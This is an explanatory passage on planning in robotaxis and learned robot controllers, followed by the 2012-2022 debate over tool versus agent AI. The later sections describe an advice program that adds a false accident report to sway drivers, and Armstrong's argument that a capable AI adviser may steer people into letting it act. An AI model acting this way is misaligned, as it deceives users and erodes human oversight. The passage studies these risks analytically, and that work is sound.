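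In *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, passenger Elliot Slade told CBS News about a ride that month. He said the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance, and that he thought he and his fiancée were going to die. Police chased the car, which eventually left the freeway.

According to Waymo's filing, the software may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, or both. An invented example shows how either fault could send a car through the cones. Suppose that braking behind a hazard has a penalty of 20 and entering a construction zone has a penalty of 100. If the software estimates the probability of a construction zone at 0.1, the expected penalty for changing lanes is 10, which is less than the penalty for braking, so the car changes lanes.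 Better recognition might raise the probability to 0.9 and the expected penalty to 90, which would keep the car out. Raising the penalty for entering a zone to 300 would also keep it out, because the expected penalty would be 30 even at a probability of 0.1.

Waymo's remedy addressed both causes. The new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them more weight against other hazards, and slow the car when it might be inside one. The company also improved its advance information about planned closures and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered one. The recall covered 3,871 fifth-generation vehicles, all those able to drive on freeways without a person at the wheel. Waymo's initial filing for the recall with NHTSA, on 17 June, described the remedy only in general terms. Waymo had begun installing the new software the day before and finished by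 29 June.

Waymo began to resume freeway operations on 25 June, according to the amended filing. Popa (2026), in *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*, dates the return of freeway rides to late July.

The remedy did not prevent further incidents. AutoSpies reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, a car on Interstate 280 in San Francisco tried to pass California Highway Patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic. Potter describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

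California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) then barred Waymo from driverless operation and testing on every freeway in the state from 11 November. In a statement quoted in KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026), the DMV called the operations "an imminent hazard to public safety" because cars kept entering zones where people were working. The order became public on 17 November and remains in force until Waymo provides evidence that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations.

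Waymo also suspended freeway rides in its other markets, though it continued tests with specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November it filed a new recall for closed lanes, which AutoSpies says covers 4,488 fifth- and sixth-generation vehicles. The Straits Times reported the next day that the company was still working on the remedy. Waymo's cars continued to make more than half a million trips a week on surface streets, according to Popa.

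Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane incidents, so its crash statistics don't include them. The company's low injury rate on city streets is therefore compatible with the DMV's finding about freeways. The incidents also show a risk of identical software, because seven cars with the same weights can all misread a row of cones on the same day, whereas a human driver may read correctly what the previous one misread.

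### Tesla's camera-based system

Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo combines them with lidar and radar. Tesla stopped fitting radar to its mass-market cars in 2021 and has never used lidar in its production cars. Cameras are cheap and capture signs, colours and gestures, but the software has to infer distances from the images, and glare or fog can affect every camera at once. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 after four crashes in poor visibility in which Tesla's driver-assistance software was in use. One of the crashes killed a pedestrian.

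In 2022 Tesla described a planner that still searched, generating candidate trajectories and scoring them for collisions, comfort and similarity to human driving. Conventional optimisation needed 1 to 5 milliseconds for each candidate, so Tesla trained a network to produce one in about a tenth of a millisecond. In 2024 the company released a version in which it said a single network trained on human driving had replaced most of the hand-written planning code. Tesla has presented this design mainly in talks and posts, which do not make clear whether the car still compares several plans before acting.

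Like Waymo, Tesla updates the whole fleet rather than individual cars. Customers' cars send back selected recordings, the company retrains its networks on them, and the cars download the result. Tesla's customer fleet has millions of cars, far more than Waymo's, but a person must supervise the software. Tesla's published safety figures for those cars therefore measure the software and the driver together, so they are not directly comparable with Waymo's driverless record.

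Tesla began carrying paying passengers in Austin, Texas, in June 2025, at first with an employee in the front passenger seat. It later launched the Cybercab, a two-seat car designed without a steering wheel or pedals, in the same city. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into the Cybercab the next day.

The freeway incidents do not show whether a robotaxi needs lidar. Waymo's cars had lidar, and Waymo attributed their mistakes to problems with recognition and priorities, which another distance sensor would not necessarily have corrected.

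## Learned world models and learned policies in robots, 1990 to 2026

Engineers can write a fairly accurate model of a car, but nobody can write equations in advance for how a particular shirt will crumple or a sheet of cardboard will bend in a gripper. Robots that handle such things have to learn from data. Engineers can use the data to train a model and keep the solver, which searches through the model's predictions while the robot works. Or they can do the optimisation during training and run only the resulting policy, as they did for the learned drone racers.

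A person can give a solver a new goal without retraining anything, provided the model predicts well near that goal. A policy reacts faster but can do only what its training prepared it for.

### Dyna

In 1990 Richard Sutton combined the two approaches in a design called Dyna. A Dyna program learns by trial and error which actions are worth taking. From the same experience it also builds a model of what each action does, and it practises on this model between real actions. One cycle has four steps:

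1. Take an action a in state s, and record the reward r and the next state s′.
2. Adjust the stored value of that action, Q(s, a).
3. Enter the outcome in the model.
4. Pick k earlier pairs of state and action, look up their outcomes in the model, and adjust their values as if they had just happened again.

Steps 2 and 4 use the same rule, a sampled version of Bellman's recursion:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

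Here α sets how far each experience shifts the value, γ discounts later rewards, and the maximum is over the actions a′ available in the next state.

Suppose a robot must drive along a corridor from cell 1 to cell 5, where it receives a reward of 1. Let α = 1 and γ = 0.9, with all values starting at zero. On the first run, only the last move gains value, because only that move led to a reward. Without practice, the value of the move from cell 3 to cell 4 rises to 0.9 on the second run, and the first move has no value until the fourth. With practice, the program can repeat the earlier moves on its model in reverse order and give the first move its value of 0.729 before the second run begins. In a maze that Sutton later used in his textbook with Andrew Barto, a program needed about 25 runs to find a nearly optimal path without practice, but only three when it took 50 practice steps after each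 real one.

Sutton also changed the maze after the program had learned it. When a barrier blocked the usual path, the program ran into it, corrected its model and found another way. When a barrier opened to create a shortcut, the program never found the shortcut, because its model still contained a wall there and its policy never led it to check. To remedy this, Sutton added a bonus during practice for actions the program had not tried for a long time. The bonus makes the program do some of the deliberate testing that Feldbaum described in 1960.

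### How a solver exploits a model's errors

A missed shortcut wastes only some time. Predicting something better than reality is more harmful, because the solver tends to choose the plans that the model overrates. Suppose that a solver compares 1,000 plans that would each take 10 minutes, and that the model's predictions are typically off by a minute in either direction. The solver will pick the plan whose time the model underestimates most, which will appear to take about 6.8 minutes but will still take 10. A more thorough search widens the gap, so that the best of 100,000 such plans would appear to take about 5.6 minutes.

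Learned models make this worse because their errors are largest where training data was sparse, and a solver can search there. In 2018 David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber trained a policy entirely inside a learned model of a video game in which monsters throw fireballs. In one version, the policy survived for an average of 2,086 time steps in the model but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than a player moving at random. The policy had learned to move in ways that stopped the model from producing fireballs. When Ha and Schmidhuber made the model's predictions more random, this trick became unreliable, and a policy trained in that model survived for an average of 1,092 steps in the real game.

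Another defence is an ensemble, a group of networks trained on different samples of the same data. Their predictions tend to be similar where data are plentiful and to differ elsewhere. If five networks made independent errors, averaging their predictions would cut the typical error in the example from 1 to 0.45, and the chosen plan's predicted cost would be about 8.6. Real ensembles help less because their networks share data and therefore make some of the same mistakes. Designers can add a penalty where the predictions differ, which keeps the solver away from unfamiliar states.

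Frequent re-planning, as in model predictive control, limits the damage from errors that build up over a long prediction, because each plan starts from a new sensor reading. But this doesn't help when the model makes the same mistake every time. If the model predicts that a gripper can pass through the edge of a table, the robot will press the gripper against the table in every cycle.

### PETS and Dreamer

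PETS, which Kurtland Chua and colleagues published in 2018, uses both defences. Each network in its ensemble predicts a range of possible next states, so the program can separate randomness in the world from a lack of data. The solver runs each candidate plan through the networks many times and compares the plans' average scores. After each trial, PETS retrains its networks on all the data collected so far, so trying a plan that exploits an error in the networks produces the data that correct it. On a simulated running robot, PETS matched two leading methods that learned without a model, with 1/8 of the data one needed and 1/125 of the data the other needed.

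Danijar Hafner and colleagues took an approach closer to Dyna. Their PlaNet system of 2019 learned a compressed description of camera images, predicted how that description would change and searched for actions with a solver. A year later, Dreamer replaced the solver with a policy trained on the predicted sequences. This training corresponds to the fourth step of Dyna, with neural networks in place of tables. When the robot moves, only the policy chooses actions. In the 2022 project DayDreamer, a four-legged robot used this method to learn within an hour, without a simulator, to roll off its back, stand up and walk. When the researchers began to push it, it learned within ten minutes to withstand the pushes or get up again quickly.

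### The cross-entropy method and V-JEPA 2-AC

In *V-JEPA 2* (2025), researchers at Meta kept the solver and used a much larger model. They first trained an encoder, a network that turns images into lists of numbers called features, on more than a million hours of internet video. The encoder learned by predicting the features of hidden parts of a video, following an architecture that Yann LeCun had proposed. Predicting features takes less computation than predicting every pixel and lets the model leave out details such as the pattern of a tablecloth.

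The researchers then froze the encoder and trained a predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on just under 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. It predicts the features of the next image from the features of the current image, the position of the gripper and a movement. The recordings were not labelled with the arm's intended task or whether it had succeeded.

A person sets a goal by supplying a photograph of the desired result. If z is the list of features for the current image, z_g the list for the photograph and s the gripper's position, the solver looks for the actions a₁, …, a_T that minimise

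‖P(a₁, …, a_T; s, z) − z_g‖₁

where P is the prediction after T steps and the bars stand for the sum of the absolute differences. The solver uses the cross-entropy method:

1. **Sample.** Draw several hundred action sequences at random from a normal distribution.
2. **Predict.** Run each sequence through the model.
3. **Score.** Measure how far each predicted result is from the goal features.
4. **Keep the best.** Discard all but a small group with the lowest scores.
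5. **Resample.** Set the mean and spread of the distribution to those of the surviving group, draw new sequences and repeat the previous steps.
6. **Act.** After a fixed number of rounds, carry out the first action of the average sequence, take a new image and start again.

For example, if a gripper should move 8 cm to the right, the solver might first try −6, −2, 1, 3, 7 and 10 cm. The best two are 7 and 10, so the next samples centre on 8.5 with a spread of 1.5. If these are 6.5, 7.8, 8.3 and 9.9, the best two are 7.8 and 8.3, and the mean moves to 8.05 with a spread of 0.25. Like the sampling controller that flew racing drones, the method needs no slopes, but it discards poor candidates completely instead of giving them small weights.

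With 800 samples, ten rounds and a horizon of one step, V-JEPA 2-AC took 16 seconds to choose each action on one graphics card. In the same study, Cosmos, an Nvidia model that generates video, took four minutes per action even with a tenth as many samples, so moving one object would have taken more than an hour.

Each movement was limited to about 13 cm because larger ones were rare in the training data. The limit also keeps the solver from exploiting the model's errors on those larger movements.

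The researchers tested the system on arms in two laboratories that did not appear in the training data. They compared it with Octo, a learned policy they had trained further on recordings from the same collection. The table gives averages over the two laboratories, with ten trials per task in each.

| Task | Octo | V-JEPA 2-AC |
|---|---|---|
| Reach a position | 100% | 100% |
| Grasp a cup | 15% | 65% |
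| Grasp a box | 0% | 25% |
| Pick up a cup and place it | 15% | 80% |
| Pick up a box and place it | 10% | 65% |

In the pick-and-place tasks, the researchers supplied three photographs showing the object in the gripper, then near its destination and finally in place. The system switched from one photograph to the next after a fixed number of steps. The researchers had therefore already divided the task into stages, and the solver only had to complete each one.

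### RoboJEPA

In *RoboJEPA*, Zholus, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2026) removed the intermediate photographs and tested how much a planner of this kind gains from a larger model. They combined 23 public datasets from 12 types of robot, containing 15,022 hours of video and 6,692 hours of recorded actions. The video total is larger because several cameras often filmed the same movement. They trained predictors with 22 million to 8 billion weights on top of a frozen encoder.

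They found that prediction error falls with computing power along the curve

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training, L is the average error over nine predicted steps, and E is the error that would remain however large C became. They fitted the curve to models with up to 2 billion weights and used it to forecast the errors of the two largest. For recordings of a real arm, the forecasts were off by 0.0006, compared with 0.002 for an ordinary power law. With the published parameters, the error falls from about 0.29 at 10²⁰ operations to 0.23 at 10²², while E is 0.22. Zholus and colleagues conclude that further progress will probably need more varied data as well as larger models.

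Better prediction also led to better plans in a simulated kitchen, where the arm gained abilities in a regular order as training increased. It could reach a position after about 10²⁰ training operations and do so while holding an object after about 3 × 10²⁰. It began to get around obstacles at about 10²¹ and to push objects towards a target at about 10²².

On the obstacle task, larger models did not consistently do better at first, and some small models beat larger ones. The models had been trained to predict only two steps ahead from their own output, but the planner fed predictions back into the model for more steps than that. Once Zholus and colleagues extended this training to ten steps, larger models did clearly better.

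On a real arm, the solver samples 4,096 sequences of five actions and keeps the best 20. It does this for 15 rounds to make the first plan, which requires about 300,000 single-step predictions. When it can start from the previous plan, it runs ten rounds. The arm carries out two actions before the solver plans again. With the largest model, a plan takes several seconds even when the work is spread over many graphics processors, and the arm stands still during that time. To keep the search manageable, the solver chooses only the gripper's position and opening and leaves its orientation fixed.

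Zholus and colleagues also tested π0.5, a learned policy from the company Physical Intelligence, on the same tasks. They made 30 attempts at each task with RoboJEPA and 50 with π0.5.

| Task | RoboJEPA, 8 billion weights | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Grasp | 67% | 5% |
| Lift and hold | 50% | 0% |
| Pick and place | 27% | 53% |

Zholus and colleagues present the π0.5 figures as context rather than a like-for-like comparison. RoboJEPA received a photograph of the finished task, while π0.5 received a written instruction. π0.5 had also had extra training on DROID, a dataset from this type of arm that was only one part of RoboJEPA's training mixture. The team suspects that π0.5 failed to lift objects because the word "lift" is rare in DROID, where most instructions are about picking things up and placing them somewhere. A planner that works from a photograph cannot fail this way, but someone has to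 arrange the finished scene and photograph it first.

Pick-and-place results also did not improve steadily with model size, since the model with 2 billion weights succeeded in 31 per cent of attempts. Each plan covers five actions out of a maximum of 20, so the solver often has to score an early step, such as closing the gripper, by how much it makes the scene resemble the final photograph, which may be very little.

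*Slot-JEPA* (2026) contains evidence that this measure of progress is a weakness. Its planner, which organises predictions around objects, succeeded in 86.1 per cent of attempts at robot-arm tasks, compared with 35.2 per cent for a planner based on V-JEPA 2.1, the encoder that RoboJEPA uses. Giving the V-JEPA planner a better predictor raised its success rate to 58.3 per cent, so poor prediction explained part of the difference. But when the researchers calculated the distance to the goal from real images, without any prediction, the V-JEPA distance still matched the gripper's true distance from its target less closely than the Slot-JEPA distance did, so even a perfect model would have left the V-JEPA planner with a poor objective.

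### How a vision-language-action model produces motion

The π0.5 policy is a vision-language-action model. Such a model starts as a network trained on images and text, mostly from the web, and further training on robot data teaches it to produce movements. Google DeepMind introduced the term in 2023 with its RT-2 model. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π∗0.6*, describe how a later Physical Intelligence model, π0.6, turns an instruction into motion:

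1. A network with 4 billion weights receives the camera images, the robot's joint angles and an instruction such as "make me an espresso".
2. The network writes the next subtask as text, such as "pick up the coffee cup".
3. A smaller network with 860 million weights, called the action expert, reads the larger one's internal activity and produces a chunk, a short sequence of joint angles and gripper commands at 50 per second.
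4. The robot carries out commands from the chunk, and the model produces another from new images. It updates the subtask less often than the movements.

If the action expert averaged the demonstrations, as simple steering networks did when they drove straight on at a junction, it would knock over a cup that some demonstrations pass on the left and others on the right. Flow matching avoids this by gradually turning random noise into a movement. During training, the program mixes a recorded chunk A with noise ε to get (1 − s)ε + sA, where s is a random number between 0 and 1. The network receives the mixture and learns to predict the direction A − ε, which leads from the noise to the recorded movement.

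If the recorded movement is 10 cm and the noise is 2 cm, the mixture halfway along, at s = 0.5, is 6 cm, and the correct answer is 8 cm, the movement minus the noise. When the robot runs, the network starts from fresh noise and follows its predicted directions in a few steps. For example, five steps of 8/5 cm lead from 2 cm to 10 cm. Depending on the starting noise, the path can go to the left or right of the cup, but it rarely goes through it.

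The robot gets a new plan several times a second, but nothing in this process compares plans against an objective.

Chunks also help a robot keep moving while it waits for a large network. In the first version of Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics, from March 2025, most of the network ran in a data centre and a small part ran on the robot. New commands took about a quarter of a second to arrive, but they came in chunks, so the robot could still carry out 50 a second. Google DeepMind followed this version with Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026.

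### π∗0.6 and learning from its own attempts

A policy that only copies demonstrations cannot become more skilful than the people who gave them, and it tends to drift into states that no demonstration covered. Amin and colleagues let π0.6 practise real tasks and trained an improved version, π∗0.6, on the results. Each round of their method, RECAP, has three parts.

The robot first attempts the task many times, and in some attempts an expert takes over by remote control to correct a mistake. A person marks each attempt as a success or a failure. A second network then learns to predict a value V, which is minus the number of steps left until the task succeeds, with a large extra penalty for failure. The program uses these values to label the actions in the data as better or worse than expected, and retrains the policy with the labels as part of its input.

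The labels depend on a quantity called the advantage:

advantage = (rewards over the next N steps) + V(afterwards) − V(now)

Each step has a reward of −1. Suppose a robot is folding a shirt and V is −400, so the task should take another 400 steps. If V has risen to −300 after 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 300 + 400 = 50, which means the robot is 50 steps ahead of the prediction. If it has instead dropped a sleeve and V is −420 after those 50 steps, the advantage is −70. Actions whose advantage exceeds a threshold are labeled "Advantage: positive", as are all corrections by experts. The policy trains on both good and bad actions, so no data is wasted. When the robot is working, the policy's input always includes the positive label, so the policy produces actions like those that received that label in training.

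When making espresso and folding varied laundry, π∗0.6 completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as the same model trained only on demonstrations of the task, and it failed about half as often. Its success rate was above 90 per cent on every task except the varied laundry. It also made espresso for 13 hours without stopping.

Amin and colleagues ran two narrower experiments without expert corrections, which show what the practice itself contributed. In one, two rounds of 300 attempts each raised the number of T-shirts and shorts folded per hour by 50 per cent. In the other, the starting policy often folded a T-shirt with its collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt properly 97 per cent of the time.

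The method still depends on people to judge attempts, correct mistakes and put objects back. It also explores very little, because new behaviour comes only from random variation in the policy and from the experts' corrections. This is enough to refine a policy that already works fairly well, but would be a slow way to discover a new technique.

### π0.7

Each version of π∗0.6 specialised in one task. *π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026), which Physical Intelligence released in April 2026, describes a single model of about 5 billion weights trained to do all these tasks and many others. The training data included recorded attempts by the π∗0.6 specialists, so the model could learn from behaviour they had found through practice.

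This data also contained failures and clumsy attempts. To keep the model from averaging good and bad technique, Ai and colleagues labelled each recording with its length, a quality score from 1 to 5 and whether the robot made a mistake. At run time, they asked the model for a fast attempt with a quality of 5 and no mistakes. This extends the positive label of π∗0.6 to several properties.

Without further training on individual tasks, π0.7 performed about as well as the specialists at espresso, laundry and box building, and it completed more laundry and boxes per hour than they did. Versions trained without the quality labels, or without the recordings of earlier models at work, did worse on all of these tasks, especially in speed.

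Ai and colleagues also tested the model in situations for which it had no direct examples. In four kitchens and two bedrooms absent from the training data, it followed sequences of three to six instructions much more reliably than π0.5 and π0.6. It folded a T-shirt with a pair of heavier, longer arms, although the data contained no folding with those arms, and did about as well as expert operators did on their first attempts with them. To load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it at first needed a person to talk it through the steps. Ai and colleagues could then use the record of such coaching to train a separate policy to give the instructions.

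The researchers tested π0.7 on instructions that contradicted its training data, which showed robots putting rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When told to do the opposite, earlier models often ignored the instruction and sorted the items as in the training data, while π0.7 followed it considerably more often. These results come from the company that built the model, on its own robots and tasks.

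### Does predicting the future at run time help?

π0.7 can also work from pictures of the near future. A separate image model with 14 billion weights receives the current camera views and a subtask such as "open the fridge door", and generates images of how the scene should look when the robot has finished. The policy then has to find the movement that leads from the present images to the generated ones. The image model produces new pictures when the subtask changes or after four seconds, while the robot continues to move.

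Ai and colleagues compared the same policy with and without these pictures. The pictures improved its performance on unusual requests, such as "pick up an object I would use to eat soup". They attribute the gain to knowledge that the image model acquired from the web. The benefit may therefore come mainly from understanding the words better, since a picture of a gripper holding a spoon shows which object the person meant. Unlike RoboJEPA's solver, the system does not generate several futures and choose between them.

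World-action models combine the two networks into one model that predicts both future images and the actions that lead to them. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) describes two such systems that grew out of video generators. DreamZero models future video and actions together. Fast-WAM also learns from video prediction during training, but it saves time by not generating video when the robot runs. Its design is based on the assumption that learning to predict video helps mainly by teaching the network how things move.

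Generated video can also mislead a robot. *Reading, Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (Wu, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of video models, distinguishes a smooth sequence of images from one that is consistent with the underlying world. A clip of a gripper lifting a wet glass can look natural even if the real glass would slip.

Fu and colleagues' LeWAM predicts features instead of video and has only about 17 million weights. It can act directly as a policy or search for a plan. When searching, it generates several plans by alternating between its policy, which proposes actions, and its model, which predicts where they lead. It then adjusts the actions step by step to bring each predicted result closer to the goal, and carries out the first part of the best plan.

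In ten simulated tasks, this search reached the goal in 93.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 50.9 per cent for an earlier feature-predicting model that used the cross-entropy method. In four of the tasks, it averaged 52.5 plans a second, while the earlier model averaged 1.6. LeWAM starts from movements that are likely under its policy, whereas most of the cross-entropy method's early samples are useless movements.

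When Fu and colleagues moved the goal from 25 steps away to 100 in four of the tasks, LeWAM succeeded 46.2 per cent of the time on average, and the earlier system 10.9 per cent. The two systems also differ in how they were trained and where their searches begin, so these comparisons do not isolate the value of predicting at run time. But the results show that a learned policy and a solver can work well together, as in the hybrid drone controller.

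### Which systems change their weights while they work

Dyna updates its stored values and its model after every real action, and DayDreamer's networks kept training while the robot walked. PETS updates its model only after a trial ends. The larger systems of 2025 and 2026 mostly keep their weights fixed while operating, as robotaxis do.

The planners therefore change their plans without changing the model. *Toward Physically Grounded JEPA World Models for Goal-Conditioned Robotic Planning*, a 2026 paper on a similar planner, states that the encoder and predictor remain fixed once the robot is in use. V-JEPA 2-AC and RoboJEPA work the same way. LeWAM uses gradient descent, the method that normally trains a network, during planning, but it adjusts the proposed actions rather than the weights.

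π∗0.6 learns from its own experience, but only between periods of work. Amin and colleagues collect a batch of attempts, retrain the networks and then send the robot back to the task. They start each round from the original pre-trained model, not from the latest version, so that errors do not build up from one round to the next. They describe this arrangement as a matter of convenience and regard continuous updating as a promising next step.

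π0.7 can take recent events into account without changing its weights. It receives up to six earlier images from each camera, one second apart, so it can allow for something that has just moved out of view. In control terms, this helps it to estimate the state but does not correct what it has learned about how objects behave.

The difference matters when something about the robot itself changes. V-JEPA 2-AC has to infer from a single camera image which way the arm will move in response to a command, often with the base of the arm out of view. If the camera is badly placed, the model predicts movements in the wrong direction. Each new image corrects the starting point of the next plan, but the prediction error remains, as it did for the cart that never updated its model. Meta's researchers moved the camera by hand until they found a position that worked.

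## The dispute over tools and agents, 2012 to 2022

Engineers can build a robotaxi or a robot arm without deciding whether to call it an agent. Researchers began to dispute the question in 2012 because some of them expected far more capable systems and disagreed about which designs would be safe. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, was deciding whether to recommend the Singularity Institute, a small group that studied how to give a superhuman AI goals that would be good for people. Holden Karnofsky, GiveWell's co-executive director, argued in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012) that the institute had neglected a safer option, an AI that only gives advice.

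### Karnofsky's case for tools

Karnofsky's example of a tool was Google Maps. The program scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, then displays the best one. A user who dislikes the route can ignore it or change the settings. A tool and an agent both begin by calculating which action A would maximise some quantity P, given a set of data D. The tool then shows A to the user, along with its likely effects and other actions that score well, whereas the agent carries out A.

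If programmers can separate the calculation from what follows it, they can choose whether the program acts on the result or displays it. Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, gave its answers aloud, but it could have listed its top candidates with their scores instead. Karnofsky saw no reason to expect deception from a tool, because it is not instructed to bring about a high value of P. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong answer first, but it would have no motive to hide the mistake.

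Karnofsky's proposal keeps the solver and the model but cuts the connection to the actuators, as in the planner that prints a route. He thought that even a very general AI could work this way. One objection was that a program might have to act to collect data. Karnofsky replied that it could work with the data it had and explain what further data it needed, and that people could gradually stop checking the kinds of request that had proved harmless. Another objection was that somebody would build an agent anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that anyone so reckless would also ignore the institute's safety theories, so the remedy was security against such people.

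### Yudkowsky's reply

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, responded in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’* (2012). He accepted that a planner that only advises might be the best design, but argued that most of the difficulty lies in the calculation, which a tool and an agent both perform.

Karnofsky had sketched a program that predicts the outcome of every possible action and reports the best action. Yudkowsky identified four parts that nobody knew how to build for general problems: a way to work out what the user wants, a model that predicts consequences, a search that finds a good plan without trying every plan, and a way to explain the result. A route planner avoids the first two problems because the user types in a destination and its maker supplies a map.

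Even for routes, the answer depends on the search method as well as the objective. Faster versions of A* accept a path that may be longer than the best one by up to a known factor. A search can also be hard even with a perfect model. Anyone can work out exactly what a sequence of turns does to a Rubik's Cube, but computer scientists needed about 30 years to find a way of solving every position in at most 20 moves.

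Explaining the result is hard too, and people can reject a bad plan only if they can judge it. If a chess computer such as Deep Blue recommends a pawn move, the full reason is a tree of billions of move sequences. A future planner might propose a DNA sequence for a protein that cures cancer, and nobody could confirm by reading the sequence that the protein would fold as predicted. Designers might then reward the program for explanations that people understand or accept. But the program would then choose words for their effect on the reader, which in control terms makes the screen an actuator.

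Yudkowsky also disputed that most software only makes suggestions, arguing that people notice only the programs that wait for a decision. A computer reallocates its memory without the user's approval, a car adjusts its fuel mixture, and a trading program places orders within microseconds.

The cube and protein examples show that advice can be hard to produce and check. They don't show that an adviser would mislead anyone, because that depends on how the program scores its advice.

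### When advice becomes an action

Suppose a program has found a route that would save a driver 10 minutes. If it describes the route plainly, 60 per cent of drivers take it. If it adds a false report of an accident on the usual road, 90 per cent do. A program that chooses the message with the highest expected saving scores the honest message 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the false one 0.9 × 10 = 9, so it sends the false one. A program that scores each message by what would happen if the driver took the route gives both a 10, so adding the false report doesn't raise the score.

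*Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) states the general rule that optimising advice for its results encourages manipulation, but optimising it for the results it would have if the client accepted it does not, because the value of those results doesn't depend on how likely the client is to accept. This supports Karnofsky's claim for tools that score their advice in the second way.

Programmers can easily get the condition wrong. In the discussion under *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of his essay, a commenter pointed out that the program might predict the results of displaying a plan rather than the results of people carrying it out. Those predictions would include people's reactions to the display, which restores the incentive to lie. Drexler adds that companies competing for users may prefer the system with the most appealing messages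 to the one with the best advice.

Stuart Armstrong argued in *Tools want to become agents* that an honest AI adviser might also recommend that it become an agent. If someone asks a very capable AI for the best way to reach a goal with the resources available, the AI is one of those resources, so the best plan may be to let it act. The plan need not say so openly, because a plan that makes people consult the AI at every step and always follow its advice has nearly the same effect. However, the argument applies only to a program that can consider plans about its own role. A route planner searches only a network of roads, so none of its possible answers would give it control of the car.

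### Gwern's case that agents will win

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay first published in 2016, the pseudonymous writer Gwern Branwen gave two reasons to expect people to abandon tool AIs.

The first is competition. Suppose a person accounts for half the time that a decision takes. However fast the program becomes, the whole process can never run more than twice as fast. In general, if the person takes a fraction h of the original time and the program becomes s times faster, the process speeds up by a factor of

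1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

With h = 0.5 and s = 10, the factor is 1.8. If the company removes the person, the factor is 20. In markets or war, a competitor that removes the person gains a large advantage.

The person's contribution can also shrink as the program improves. Gwern describes a form of chess in which people and programs play as teams. At first the people chose most of the moves, but later they picked from moves the programs suggested. By about 2007, human mistakes, including mouse slips, decided many games. Drivers who always follow directions likewise lose practice at noticing bad ones.

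The second reason is that a program can learn more from less data if it chooses the data itself. Suppose a program has to find the lowest of 1,000 brake settings at which a wheel locks. If it can choose each test after seeing the previous result, it can halve the range each time and finish in ten tests. A list of tests fixed in advance would have to include nearly every setting to guarantee the right answer. Feldbaum's dual control relies on the same fact, that actions also produce information.

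Gwern adds that an agent can always choose to do nothing except report, so the best possible agent is at least as good as the best possible tool. The comparison assumes that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help, and it leaves out the harm an agent can do while it learns. Karnofsky's answer about data also works for the brake tests, because a person could carry out each test the program requests. Having a person approve each test is easy for ten tests but impractical for thousands a second.

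Gwern also doubts that Google Maps is just a tool, because drivers change the traffic by following its directions. Suppose 1,000 drivers an hour can take a main road, which always takes 20 minutes, or a shortcut, which takes 10 minutes plus a minute for every 50 cars on it. If the program gives every driver the route that looks fastest on the latest readings, it sends everybody to the shortcut when it is empty, and the journey takes 30 minutes. It then sends the next hour's drivers to the main road, the shortcut empties, and the cycle repeats. A planner with live traffic data is therefore part of a closed loop in which the drivers are the actuators, unlike a planner that prints routes from an old map.

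### Drexler's bounded services

Drexler agreed that speed would favour direct control by AI in tasks such as missile guidance and trading. But he denied that competition required a single system with broad goals. People value particular services, such as driving a car or proving a theorem, and no one service needs every ability. Another service can provide general capability by developing new services on request. Each system does a limited task, and engineers can test it separately or have another system check it.

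Drexler's services include agents with limited tasks. He calls self-driving cars agents but notes that they do not learn individually. Developers such as Waymo collect experience from the whole fleet and use it to improve the software centrally. Robotaxis fit both writers' accounts. Gwern wrote that people want to arrive without driving more than they want good directions, and passengers now pay for that. The robotaxi system is also a bounded service of the kind Drexler described.

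Drexler expected people to stay in charge of less urgent decisions. A system that can make excellent strategic decisions can also suggest excellent options, and choosing among them need not take long. In AI research, he argued that people slow the work down if they take part in each step, but not if they set the aims or monitor the process. He limited this point to research because its results need not affect the world directly. A car's actions do, and in the Tempe crash the person who was supposed to be monitoring the car intervened too late.

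Drexler acknowledged that people could use services to build a dangerous general agent, and that several connected services might behave like an agent that nobody designed. He saw no sharp line between agents and other systems.

### Search inside the system

In *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019), Evan Hubinger and colleagues asked whether training could produce a neural network that runs a search of its own, perhaps for something its designers did not intend. They therefore needed to distinguish such a network from one that merely performs well. Under their definition, which Abram Demski quotes in *Selection vs Control* (2019), a system is an optimiser if it searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for those that score high on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". A bottle cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it is not an optimiser, because its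 designer did the optimising.

The definition can classify two machines differently even if they behave identically. In the earlier example, the linear-quadratic regulator and a one-step MPC controller gave the same command, −0.618 times the distance from the target. As long as the motor can deliver that command, nobody could tell the two apart from outside. But only the MPC controller searches for the command, so only it is an optimiser by this definition. In *Search-in-Territory vs Search-in-Map* (2021), Wentworth makes the same point about controllers like the regulator, which can minimise an expected cost under some model without containing that model.

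The internal difference matters when the task changes. If an engineer doubles the penalty on effort in the MPC controller's objective, the solver finds the new command by itself, but the regulator keeps using 0.618 until the engineer calculates a new multiplier.

### Selection and control

Demski thought that a definition based on internal search left out too many powerful systems. He divided optimisation into selection and control. A selection process can try any option, receives a score for each, and is judged only by its final choice. A* and the programs that train neural networks work this way. A control process, such as a heat-seeking missile, has sensors and actuators. It gets only one path through the world, so it cannot try several and keep the best, and each decision affects what it can do next.

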